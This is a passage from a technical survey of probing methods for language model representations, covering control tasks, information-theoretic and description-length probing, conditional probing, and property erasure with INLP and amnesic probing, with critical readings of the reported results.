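The probes could detect position to some extent, since they scored above 0.5 on the origin control. But success rates at each position explain little of the real score. The probes beat the within-position control on all 25 tasks for both models, though Qwen's margin was only 0.04 on a task that involved judging causes.

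Neither control rules out a shortcut based on the question. Some questions are probably easier than others, so activations from many points in their reasoning lead to the right answer. A probe could do well on the real labels by detecting easy questions, but this wouldn't help on the shuffled labels, because shuffling across questions removes the link between a question and its success rate. Researchers could test for this shortcut by scoring the probe separately within each question, where it would have to distinguish activations that lead to the right answer from others in the same chain of reasoning that don't.

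## Labels measured in bits: description length and information

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks to find out whether a high score means that a representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) calls this a false dichotomy. It defines probing as estimating the mutual information between a property and a representation, which makes the two possibilities the same. The definition also implies that researchers could know the outcome of many probing experiments without running them.

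### Why the strongest probe should win

The argument has four steps:

1. The purpose of probing is to find out how much information a representation holds about a property, and mutual information is the natural measure of this.
2. The model computes the representation from the sentence. By the data processing inequality, the representation therefore holds no more information about the property than the sentence does.
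3. No two words in context receive exactly the same vector, so one could in principle recover the sentence from the vectors. The representation then holds exactly as much information as the sentence.
4. A probe can only underestimate the mutual information, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is.

The fourth step follows from the probe's cross-entropy, which is

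*H_q*(*z* | *h*) = *H*(*z* | *h*) + KL

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and those that the probe *q* assigns. It is never negative, so *H*(*z*) − *H_q*(*z* | *h*) is at most *I*(*z*; *h*). For example, English part-of-speech tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits in the data that Pimentel and colleagues used. Their best probe on BERT had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits, so BERT's vectors hold at least 3.38 bits about the tag, apart from sampling error.

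The third step is plausible for BERT. There are infinitely many more possible vectors than sentences, so two sentences are extremely unlikely to get exactly the same vector, at least if we ignore the limited precision of computer arithmetic. But the step fails for averaged word vectors, which lose word order. Probing for mutual information can still be informative when a representation discards something.

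Pimentel and colleagues also objected to control tasks. A lookup table with no learned weights solves a control task as well as anything can, so selectivity favors probes that are bad at memorizing. They asked why researchers should penalize memorization, since knowing a language includes knowing its words. However, Hewitt and Liang wanted to penalize memorization by the probe, which learns from the researcher's labels, not memorization by the language model.

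### Control functions

In place of control tasks, Pimentel and colleagues proposed control functions. A control function *c* reduces the representation to something simpler, such as a vector for the word without its context. The gain is

*G* = *I*(*z*; *h*) − *I*(*z*; *c*(*h*)).

The true gain cannot be negative, because *c*(*h*) depends only on *h*. With perfect probes, the gain would measure how much the rest of the sentence reveals about a word's tag beyond what the word itself reveals. That amount is a property of the language, so it would be the same for every representation that loses no information, a consequence Pimentel and colleagues accept.

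They estimated the gain for multilingual BERT in eleven languages, using fastText vectors for the control. For each estimate, they trained 50 MLP probes with random settings and kept the one that did best on validation data. The table gives results in bits for five of the languages.

| Language | Entropy of tags | Left after fastText | Left after BERT | Gain for tags | Gain for dependency labels |
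|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| English | 3.61 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Czech | 3.33 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Finnish | 3.17 | 0.19 | 0.25 | −0.06 | 0.10 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.23 | 0.36 | −0.13 | 0.05 |

BERT did better than fastText on tags in only five of the eleven languages. On dependency labels it did better in all eleven, by at most 12% (in English). Pimentel and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes little more about syntax than a simple baseline. But the 12% is a share of the labels' total entropy, and the word alone accounts for most of that entropy. In English, fastText left 1.00 bit of uncertainty about the dependency label, and BERT removed more than half of it. The comparison may also favor fastText, which had separate vectors for each language, while a single BERT model covered them all.

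A true gain cannot be below zero, so the negative gains must be estimation errors. Pimentel and colleagues attribute them to limited training data, which kept the probes from extracting all the information in BERT's vectors. If so, the experiment measured how much these probes could learn to extract, not mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues end by urging researchers to define "ease of extraction" and study that instead.

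### Do the two kinds of control agree?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang's distinction. They rewrote the cross-entropy as

*H_q*(*z* | *h*) = *H*(*z*) − *I*(*z*; *h*) + KL.

A probe can have low cross-entropy because the representation holds a lot of information or because the probe has learned the task well, which makes the KL divergence small. Cross-entropy combines both causes in a single number.

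They also argued that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent. If one measures selectivity in cross-entropy, selectivity and gain both estimate mutual information with an error equal to the difference between two KL terms. The two errors differ only by terms that depend on the randomization. The proof assumes the random labels are independent of the representation. In Hewitt and Liang's design they are not, because the representation reveals the word, which determines the random label.

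The experimental evidence that selectivity and gain agree is weak. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes with more than 10,000 combinations of settings and ranked them by each criterion. The rank correlation between the two was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They describe this as high agreement because two versions of the same criterion, one based on accuracy and the other on cross-entropy, correlated no better (0.06 to 0.18). But none of these rankings seem to agree much. Belinkov nevertheless reports that selectivity and gain are almost equivalent in theory and practice.

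### Information that a limited reader can use

A definition of the kind that Pimentel and colleagues wanted already existed. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a set *V* of predictors that a reader can use, such as all linear probes. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average cost that any predictor *f* in the set can achieve,

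*H_V*(*z* | *h*) = inf over *f* in *V* of E[−log₂ *f*(*z* | *h*)]

where E is the average over examples and "inf" means the greatest lower bound. The usable information, or *V*-information, is

*I_V*(*h* → *z*) = *H_V*(*z*) − *H_V*(*z* | *h*)

where *H_V*(*z*) is the lowest cost without the representation. If *V* contains every possible function, this equals mutual information. For a certain set of linear regressions, it equals *R*² times the variance of the property, up to the choice of units.

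Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through processing. Suppose *x*₁ and *x*₂ are fair coin tosses and the property is their XOR. The two tosses determine the property, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But a linear probe can do no better than give both answers a probability of ½ every time. Encoding the property with the probe then takes 1 bit per example, so the usable information is 0. If a layer adds the product *x*₁*x*₂, a linear probe can bring the code length arbitrarily close to 0, and the usable information rises to 1 bit while the mutual information stays the same.

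Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages. In theory, they hold all the information in the original text, but a reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing from them. Decryption creates usable information in the same sense that a network's layers do.

This rejects the first step of the argument for the strongest probe, because mutual information is the wrong measure of what a limited reader could get from a layer. The choice of probe becomes part of the question, since a linear probe and an MLP probe on the same layer measure different quantities rather than giving better and worse estimates of the same one. The definition does not specify which set *V* is right. To measure what the original model can use, *V* would ideally contain whatever its later layers can compute, which may be neither linear nor a small MLP.

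Mutual information is hard to estimate when the data have many dimensions, and *V*-information is easier. Xu and colleagues prove upper bounds on its estimation error that depend on the complexity of *V* and typically shrink as one over the square root of the number of examples. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses *V*-information and describes its key strength as allowing many comparisons on one scale, bits of usable information. The paper also uses a version for single examples, which is negative when a model would predict better by ignoring the input.

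### Sending labels in blocks

*V*-information depends on the best probe in a set, but not on how many examples are needed to find it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) introduced a measure that also accounts for this number. In its setup, Alice has representations and their labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible.

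Without a model, a label from one of four classes takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so 1,000 labels take 2,000. If Alice and Bob share a probe, Alice can send him a label in −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the probe gives the correct label. A label with a probability of ½ takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 0.87 needs only 0.2 bits. The total is the probe's cross-entropy, summed over all the labels. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, and sending it also takes bits.

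The online code avoids sending the probe. Alice and Bob agree in advance on the probe's design, its random starting weights and its training procedure. Alice sends a first block of labels without a model. Both of them train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the second block. They then retrain on both blocks, and continue until Bob has all the labels. With *K* classes and *t*₁ labels in the first block, the total is

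*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*(label | representation)

where the sum covers all later labels, and each probability comes from the probe trained on the blocks before it. Nobody actually sends anything, since only the theoretical length matters.

Suppose a probe learns quickly from representation A and slowly from representation B but ends up equally good on both. Alice sends the 1,000 labels in four blocks.

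| Labels in block | Bits per label, A | Total, A | Bits per label, B | Total, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 2.0 | 250 | 2.0 | 250 |
| 125 | 0.4 | 50 | 1.6 | 200 |
| 250 | 0.2 | 50 | 0.8 | 200 |
| 500 | 0.2 | 100 | 0.2 | 100 |
| All 1,000 | | 450 | | 750 |

A probe trained on all the data might be equally accurate on both representations, but the code for B is two thirds longer. Voita and Titov interpret part of each code's length as the bits needed to describe the probe. If the final probe encodes the labels at 0.2 bits each, they take 200 bits, which leaves 250 bits for the probe on A and 550 for the probe on B.

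The variational code includes the probe's weights directly. Each weight has a probability distribution instead of an exact value, and weights that can vary without harming the predictions cost little to send. The length is

KL(β ‖ α) + E[−Σ log₂ *p*(label | representation)]

where α is a distribution over the weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, β is the distribution after training, and the average is over weights drawn from β. Training minimizes the whole expression and removes units that the probe doesn't need.

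Both codes explain why earlier researchers had to restrict their probes to see clear differences. Zhang and Bowman reduced the training data, and Hewitt and Liang reduced the size of the probe. In Voita and Titov's terms, both were indirect ways of measuring the strength of the regularity connecting the representations to the labels.

### Real tags, random tags and untrained networks

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with an MLP probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units, a design with low selectivity. The table gives online code lengths in thousands of bits.

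| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First LSTM layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second LSTM layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the first LSTM layer, the accuracies for real and random tags are less than six points apart, but the code for random tags is more than five times as long. With the variational code, the probe for real tags on that layer kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, while the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260.

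On the input layer, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, yet the random tags still have the longer code. Voita and Titov say that description length is correct here and accuracy is not, which is a little too harsh. The input layer identifies the word but has no context, so one should expect higher accuracy on random tags. The longer code also shows that the probe had to learn those tags word by word.

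Code length was also more stable than accuracy. On the input layer, accuracy was higher for random tags than for real ones with some of the ten probe designs and lower with others, but the code for random tags was always longer. Changing the random seed could reverse the order of the two LSTM layers by accuracy, but not by code length.

To compare ELMo with an untrained network, Voita and Titov kept ELMo's input layer and replaced all the weights above it with random ones. They used seven of Tenney and colleagues' edge-probing tasks. The results below are for the first LSTM layer and the online code, again in thousands of bits.

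| Task | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, random weights | Code, trained | Code, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 | 95.7 | 192 | 294 |
| Constituents | 86.4 | 77.6 | 570 | 1,081 |
| Dependencies | 94.0 | 90.3 | 74 | 106 |
| Named entities | 95.0 | 93.5 | 27 | 35 |
| Semantic roles | 91.9 | 84.4 | 212 | 365 |
| Coreference | 92.9 | 90.7 | 51 | 65 |
| Relations | 75.2 | 69.1 | 8.8 | 11.8 |

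For parts of speech, the random network's accuracy is only 2.1 points lower, but its code is 53% longer. Voita and Titov take such results to show that accuracy hides the effect of training. Much of the contrast disappears when error rates are compared instead, because the error rate nearly doubles, from 2.2% to 4.3%. In most of the seven tasks, the percentage increase in the error rate is about as large as the increase in code length, or larger. Description length therefore adds less to this comparison than to the one with random tags.

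The two codes usually agreed. An exception was coreference on the second LSTM layer, where the variational code was slightly longer for the trained network than for the random one (56.8 against 54.3), while the online code was shorter (55 against 65). The variational result contradicts the paper's statement that random networks always have longer codes.

### Is description length a better measure?

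Ray Choudhury and Kalra, who had found that many test items repeat the training data, doubted that description length is inherently better than accuracy. For a simple probe with *p* weights and *n* examples, a standard approximation puts the cost of the probe at

(*p*/2) log₂ *n*

bits, plus a term that hardly matters when *n* is large. The cost then depends on the size of the probe and of the dataset but not on the representation. If researchers compare two networks with the same probe and the same large dataset, this cost cancels out, and only the quality of the predictions remains.

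The approximation doesn't seem to fit these experiments. A linear probe for 45 tags on ELMo's 1,024 dimensions has 46,080 weights. With 950,028 training examples, the formula gives about 458,000 bits for the probe alone. Voita and Titov's entire code for the real tags took 96,000 bits, even though their probe was much larger. The formula holds only when there are enough examples to determine every weight precisely, and a probe can apparently do well without that precision. Ray Choudhury and Kalra also applied the formula only to simple probes, while Voita and Titov used MLPs.

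Their experiments are stronger evidence for the point than the formula is, because ordinary linear and MLP probes clearly separated trained from untrained networks on most datasets once the repeated items were removed. They limit their doubt to large datasets and say they are not criticizing information-theoretic probing in general.

Description length still depends on the researcher's choices. The online code changes with the probe's design and the block sizes, and the variational code changes with the distribution α. There is some evidence that description length is also related to a model's predictions. Belinkov cites work by Lovering and colleagues, who found that models' predictions were more often consistent with a property when the property was easy to extract, as measured by description length.

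### Accuracy against complexity

A description length combines accuracy and effort in one number. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) instead report the two separately, training many probes and plotting each one's accuracy against its complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the line through these probes shows the highest accuracy reached at each level of complexity.

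For linear probes, they measured complexity by the nuclear norm of *W*, the sum of its singular values, which is small when the probe uses few directions and small weights. For MLP probes, they shuffled the labels of individual tokens and measured how well the probe could fit them in training. This use of shuffled labels does measure capacity, because the score comes from the training data.

Considering only the simplest probes gave the absurd result that the best representation for tagging was a one-hot vector, which identifies only the word. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot and fastText vectors gave more accurate tagging than BERT at every level of probe complexity. Pimentel and colleagues attribute these results to the tasks. In English, a dictionary built from the training data gets 86% of tags and 68% of dependency labels right, so there is little left to gain from context.

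They therefore recommend parsing whole sentences. To compare representations on this task, they computed the area under each line, called the hypervolume. In English it was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.39 for random word vectors. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but in Marathi it scored 0.25 against fastText's 0.27. The Marathi training set has only about 3,000 words, so the result may reflect the amount of data more than BERT's knowledge of Marathi.

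*Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) goes further and treats measuring ease of learning as the whole purpose of probing. A representation's inductive bias is the set of solutions it leads a learner to favor, and the paper proposes a Bayesian measure of how well that bias suits a task. On some tasks, fastText again scored higher than BERT.

### What a layer adds to a baseline

Suppose a layer encodes part-of-speech tags only for ambiguous words such as *walks*, which can be a noun or a verb. A probe on this layer would score lower than a probe on word vectors, because most words are not ambiguous. Subtracting the word-vector score from the layer's score would give a negative result, although the layer contains exactly the information that the word vectors lack.

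Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solved this problem by giving the baseline to both probes. If *b* is the word vector and *h* the layer's representation, the conditional score is

score of a probe on [*b*; *h*] − score of a probe on [*b*; 0]

where the brackets join two vectors into one and the zeros fill the place of the missing representation. Measured in cross-entropy, this estimates the usable information in *h* beyond what *b* already provides. With mutual information the change would make no difference, because a lossless layer already contains the word. A limited probe may not be able to extract it, however. This is probably why Pimentel and colleagues measured negative gains. A conditional probe can ignore the layer and use the baseline alone, so apart from overfitting its score should not fall below zero.

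Hewitt and Liang suspected that ELMo's first LSTM layer gave the best part-of-speech predictions because word identity is easier to decode from that layer. Hewitt and colleagues tested this with linear probes. The table gives the results in bits.

| Property | Baseline subtracted: first layer | Baseline subtracted: second layer | Conditional: first layer | Conditional: second layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
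| Coarse part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Fine part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entity | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The first layer's lead on parts of speech shrinks from 0.04 bits to 0.02 on the coarse tags and 0.01 on the fine ones. The remaining lead may be noise, because the measurements contain errors of at least about 0.01 bits. A conditional score should never be lower than the corresponding difference, since a probe with both inputs can do anything that a probe with only the layer can do, but for sentiment it is lower by 0.01. The first layer keeps a clear lead on dependency labels.

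On RoBERTa, subtracting the baseline made part-of-speech information appear to decline in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the information already in the word vector accounted for most of this decline, while the information not available from the word vector persisted much deeper into the network. For named entities and sentiment, the two methods led to the same conclusions. When a part-of-speech probe does worse on a late layer, the layer may have lost information about the word's identity but retained information from the context.

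## Erasing a property: does the model use what the probe finds?

Conditional probes show what a layer adds to the word vectors, but not whether later layers use it. Hupkes and colleagues used their diagnostic classifiers to try to find out which of two strategies a network followed in nested arithmetic. The network was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a relative of the LSTM, with 15 hidden units. It read expressions such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) one symbol at a time and had to output the answer.

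A recursive strategy works out each bracket separately and stores the unfinished results. After the 3 in this expression, it holds the value of the current bracket, 2 − 3 = −1. A cumulative strategy keeps a running total and flips the signs inside any bracket that follows a minus, so it holds 5 − 2 + 3 = 6 at the same point. Hupkes and colleagues trained linear probes to predict both sets of values from the network's states. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the correlation between predicted and correct values was 0.95 for the cumulative strategy and 0.52 for the recursive one.

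They conclude that the network roughly follows the cumulative strategy. But the fit was poor for expressions whose brackets all nest to the right, which should be easy for the cumulative strategy because it needs no stored signs there. The decoded total also changed gradually, while the strategy's total changes in jumps. The comparison makes the recursive strategy unlikely, but some third strategy could also produce a decodable running total.

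### Correcting a model's record of number

*Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) used probes to change a network's state as well as to read it. The paper studied subject–verb agreement in an LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", the model has to retain the information that *keys* is plural despite the singular noun *cabinet*, which linguists call an attractor. The probes used the model's states to predict whether the main verb should be singular or plural.

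On the upper layer's cell state, the probes averaged 91% accuracy in sentences where the model preferred the correct verb, and 65% where it preferred the wrong one. In the second group, accuracy was already lower at the subject, before any attractor had appeared. Giulianelli and colleagues therefore intervened at the subject. They calculated how the probe's error depended on the activations and changed the activations slightly to reduce it. If the probe is a logistic regression with weights *w*, the step is

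*h′* = *h* + η(*y* − *p*)*w*

where *y* is 1 if the verb should be plural and 0 if not, *p* is the probability of "plural" according to the probe, and η was 0.5. The model then read the rest of the sentence as usual. Researchers later used a similar step to change board positions in a network trained on Othello moves.

The intervention raised the share of sentences in which the model preferred the correct verb from 78.1% to 85.4%. On nonsense sentences, made by replacing the original words with random ones of the same grammatical form, the share rose from 70.7% to 75.6%. Before the intervention, the model slightly preferred the incorrect *suggest* in "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests". Intervening at *estimate* lowered the log probability of *suggest* from −5.70 to −6.44 and left that of *suggests* almost unchanged (−5.75 before, −5.69 after).

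Giulianelli and colleagues take this as evidence that the probes found features the model uses. The test set was small, with 41 original sentences and nine nonsense versions of each, so the gains amount to about three more correct answers on the originals and 18 more on the 369 nonsense sentences. They also report no comparison with random changes of the same size, or with changes toward the wrong grammatical number. Still, a small change at the subject had an effect at the verb several words later, which suggests that the model's choice of verb depends at least partly on the probe's direction.

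### Properties that cannot help with the task

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, approached the same question by training encoders on data in which a property always had the same value, and so could not help to tell the answers apart. The task was natural language inference on MultiNLI, which has 392,702 training pairs. For tense, they kept only the 69,652 pairs in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense. They built similar control datasets with only singular subjects (102,452 pairs) and only singular objects (43,178).

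For comparison, they trained the same encoders on equal-sized random samples of MultiNLI. They then probed all the encoders with Conneau and colleagues' tasks, using an MLP with 200 hidden units. The table gives accuracies for an LSTM that reads in both directions and averages its states; guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Pretrained word vectors: ordinary data | Pretrained word vectors: constant property | Vectors learned from scratch: ordinary data | Vectors learned from scratch: constant property |
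|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Whether the property varied in the training data made almost no difference to how well a probe could decode it. With pretrained vectors, the gap in probe accuracy was below three points for all four encoder designs that Ravichander and colleagues tried. Most of the decodable information came from the pretrained vectors, although some remained without them.

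The control was imperfect because Ravichander and colleagues chose which sentences to keep by applying simple rules to automatic parses. These rules agreed with Conneau and colleagues' labels only 88% to 89% of the time, so the "constant" property probably varied in some pairs. To rule this out, Ravichander and colleagues also used an artificial task, in which the encoder had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. They inserted the letter *c* at random into half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the answer, but probes could detect its presence with accuracy well above chance. Smaller encoders retained less of this irrelevant information, perhaps because they had less capacity.

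These results fit the earlier experiments with untrained networks, which also pass on much of the information in their input. Training rewards a network for keeping the information its task requires, but does not necessarily penalize it for keeping other information.

### Iterative nullspace projection

If a model uses a property, removing the property from its representations should harm its output. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a method for this, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). For a property with two values, a linear probe has one weight vector *w*. Subtracting from each representation its component along *w* gives

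*Ph* = *h* − (*w* · *h* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*.

Since *w* · *Ph* = 0, the probe gives the same output for every input. A new linear probe may still predict the property, because several directions can carry information about it. The researchers therefore train another probe on the projected representations, project out its direction, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. With more than two classes, each round removes several directions.

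Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on GloVe vectors for words with a strong male or female bias. At first, a linear classifier could tell the two groups apart perfectly. After 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3%, but an MLP with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. The method therefore removes the information that linear probes can detect, but can leave much that a nonlinear classifier can still use.

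### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test which properties BERT-base needs to predict words. They removed six properties, one at a time, from the last layer and passed the altered vectors to the output layer.

They added two controls. Removing any large set of directions may do damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. In the second control, which they call selectivity (unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure), they gave the model the property's correct labels as extra inputs and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the damage.

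The table shows word-prediction accuracy when BERT can see the word it has to predict. Before any removal it was 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed (of 768) | Property removed | Random directions removed | Labels given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
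| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Removing phrase boundaries did not make BERT worse at predicting words, although a probe could detect the boundaries with more than 80% accuracy. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT uses parts of speech, dependency labels and named entities to predict words, but that a high probe score for a property does not by itself mean that a model uses it.

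The evidence that the model uses dependency labels is weak. Removing the property lowered accuracy by 87 points, but removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12.3%, so only about five of those points were specific to the property. The evidence is better for coarse parts of speech, where random removal lowered accuracy by fewer than five points and removing the property lowered it by 32. Across the six properties, the more directions were removed, the larger the drop, so the drops can't be used to rank the properties by importance. Elazar and colleagues decline to rank them for a similar reason. They report that probe accuracy and importance are uncorrelated, but they calculate this from the same drops and only six properties. The phrase-boundary results are better evidence for their conclusion.

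The second control also has limitations. Supplying the labels without removing anything raised accuracy by three to four points, so a full recovery would mean reaching 97% or 98%, not 94%. Elazar and colleagues report no test in which they retrained the output layer without giving back the labels, so some of the recovery may come from retraining.

Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the word to be predicted masked, as it mostly was in BERT's training. Accuracy started at 57% to 58%. Removing information about coarse parts of speech lowered it to 33.3%, compared with 54.6% for removing random directions. Removing information about where phrases end now lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random directions, so BERT may use phrase boundaries a little when it has to guess. For dependency labels, the procedure removed nominally 820 directions from a 768-dimensional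 space. This left nothing, and the random control gave the same accuracy of 4.7%.

BERT's errors on different kinds of words are more informative than its average accuracy. Removing coarse part-of-speech information cut its accuracy on hidden conjunctions from 78% to 4% and on determiners from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT also replaced many grammatical words with content words, such as *and* with *rotate*. For 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, a tagger classed 200 of BERT's predictions as nouns or verbs before the removal and 3,982 after it. One would expect such errors from a model that had lost information about word classes.

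Elazar and colleagues also removed properties from earlier layers. When the word was visible and they removed coarse parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, new probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. Later layers had evidently made the property linearly readable again, which nonlinear layers can do. Tenney, Das and Pavlick had placed parts of speech early in BERT, but removing them at layer 11 harmed word prediction most, with a loss of 41 points, so a property that is easy to read in early layers can still matter most near the output.

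*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) also separates what a probe can decode from what the model uses. It approximated parts of the language model Gemma-2-2B with features that are mostly inactive, then traced which of them contributed to a linear probe's toxicity score and which to the model's next word. Switching off the features that contributed only to the probe's score cut it from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. Switching off those that contributed only to the next word changed that word every time but moved the probe's score by less than one point.

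The separation partly results from the design, because Palit and colleagues chose the first group of features for not contributing to the next word. Switching off the features that contributed to both the probe's score and the next word lowered the score by 66 and changed the next word in 38% of prompts. So some of the features that make toxicity decodable also affect the output.

### Two conclusions that seem to conflict

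Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that probes find features a model uses, while Elazar and colleagues concluded that a good probe score does not show that the model uses the property. Both conclusions can be true because the first concerns grammatical number in one LSTM, which needs it to choose a verb. The second is that a good score does not always mean use, and one decodable property that a model does not need is enough to establish this. Elazar and colleagues also found properties that BERT apparently does use.

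The two interventions also test different things. Giulianelli and colleagues added information about number and checked whether the model's output changed to match, while Elazar and colleagues removed information and checked whether the model still performed well. A model with two copies of a property might change its output when researchers alter one copy, yet still perform well when they delete that copy.

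Suppose that a property *y* is +1 or −1 equally often, and that a layer represents it as (*y*, *y* + *e*), where *e* is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. A linear probe fitted by least squares puts all its weight on the first coordinate, which gives *y* exactly. Projecting out the probe's direction leaves (0, *y* + *e*). A new probe can still predict *y* from the sign of the second coordinate, with 97.7% accuracy.

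The effect on a model's output depends on how the model reads the layer. The table shows how often three possible models output the correct value of *y*.

| The model's output | Before removal | One direction removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the first coordinate | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Sign of the second coordinate | 97.7% | 97.7% | 50% |
| Sign of their sum | over 99.9% | 97.7% | 50% |

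All three models use the property. But if researchers removed only the first direction, the second model's behavior would not change, and they might wrongly conclude that it ignores the property. They could avoid this error by training a new probe after the removal and seeing that it still works.

### What refitting a probe recovers

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, ran this check on five kinds of small network: transformers, LSTMs, GRUs and two versions of Mamba, a newer recurrent design. Each network had four layers of 128 units. The networks had to track whether the number of ones so far in a string was odd or even (its parity), the combined result of a series of permutations, or how deeply a series of brackets was nested.

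Removing a probe's direction barely affected how well a new probe performed. Accuracy stayed at 100% for bracket depth in the first layer of a transformer, and rose from 98.7% to 98.8% for parity in the last layer of a Mamba network. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe scored within 0.02 of the old one, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

When Jiang used INLP instead, the conclusions about whether the networks use the property changed. On parity and permutations, removing one direction had reduced the networks' accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing up to 100 directions eliminated between 78% and 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of network and task, while removing the same number of random directions eliminated at most 4%. The networks had seemed not to use the property because removing one direction left most of it in place.

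The stronger test was often incomplete too. In 12 of the 15 combinations, at least some runs reached the limit of 100 directions before new probes fell to chance. After the removal, probes could still read parity from the LSTMs with 86% accuracy, although the LSTMs had lost 96.5% of their accuracy above chance. By Jiang's standard, a test of whether a network needs a property requires that probes can no longer read it, so this loss does not show that the LSTMs need parity. In one Mamba run, removing 23 directions brought a new probe down to 51.4% accuracy, but the network still solved the task. It may have used a nonlinear record of parity, or no record of parity from that layer.

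Jiang argues that the size of the performance drop after removing one direction doesn't show whether a model needs a property. This is right, but a large drop can still be evidence that the model uses the property. In the example above, the model that reads only the first coordinate fails because it uses the property, even though another copy is available.

### Erasing too much

Repeated projection makes it less likely that a copy of the property survives, but more likely that other information disappears. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, showed that even the first projection can remove other information, because a probe may put weight on features that are merely correlated with the property even when another set of features predicts it perfectly. Their proof concerns classifiers that place the boundary as far as possible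 from the nearest training points. Linear support vector machines, which Elazar and colleagues used as probes, are designed to do this.

Suppose a model represents each person by two coordinates, the first for profession and the second for gender, and the sign of each coordinate gives its value. Each person has one of four equally common representations, (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −3) or (−1, 3). A gender probe that uses only the second coordinate is always right, and the nearest points are at a distance of 1 from its boundary. Using the sum of the coordinates is also always right and increases that distance to 2/√2, or about 1.41. A probe trained to maximize the distance therefore uses the sum, which gives profession as much weight as gender.

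Projecting out this direction moves both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to (0, 0), which makes their professions indistinguishable. A model that had predicted profession from the first coordinate, without using gender, would have to guess for half of the people. Amnesic probing would count this drop in accuracy as evidence that the model used gender.

In experiments on four datasets, Kumar and colleagues found that INLP removed more of the features needed for the main task as their correlation with the unwanted property grew. Eventually the main classifier could only guess. This problem casts more doubt on Elazar and colleagues' positive results than on their phrase-boundary result, where erasure had no effect, because removing too much cannot explain a lack of effect. Their results for determiners and conjunctions still suggest that BERT uses something close to part of speech, though it might partly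 be a correlated feature, such as how common a word is.

### Erasure without a trained probe

One way to avoid the bias of trained probes is to calculate the direction from averages. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removes only the direction between the two classes' average representations. For gender in word vectors, this one projection worked about as well against linear classifiers as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the words' nearest neighbors less.

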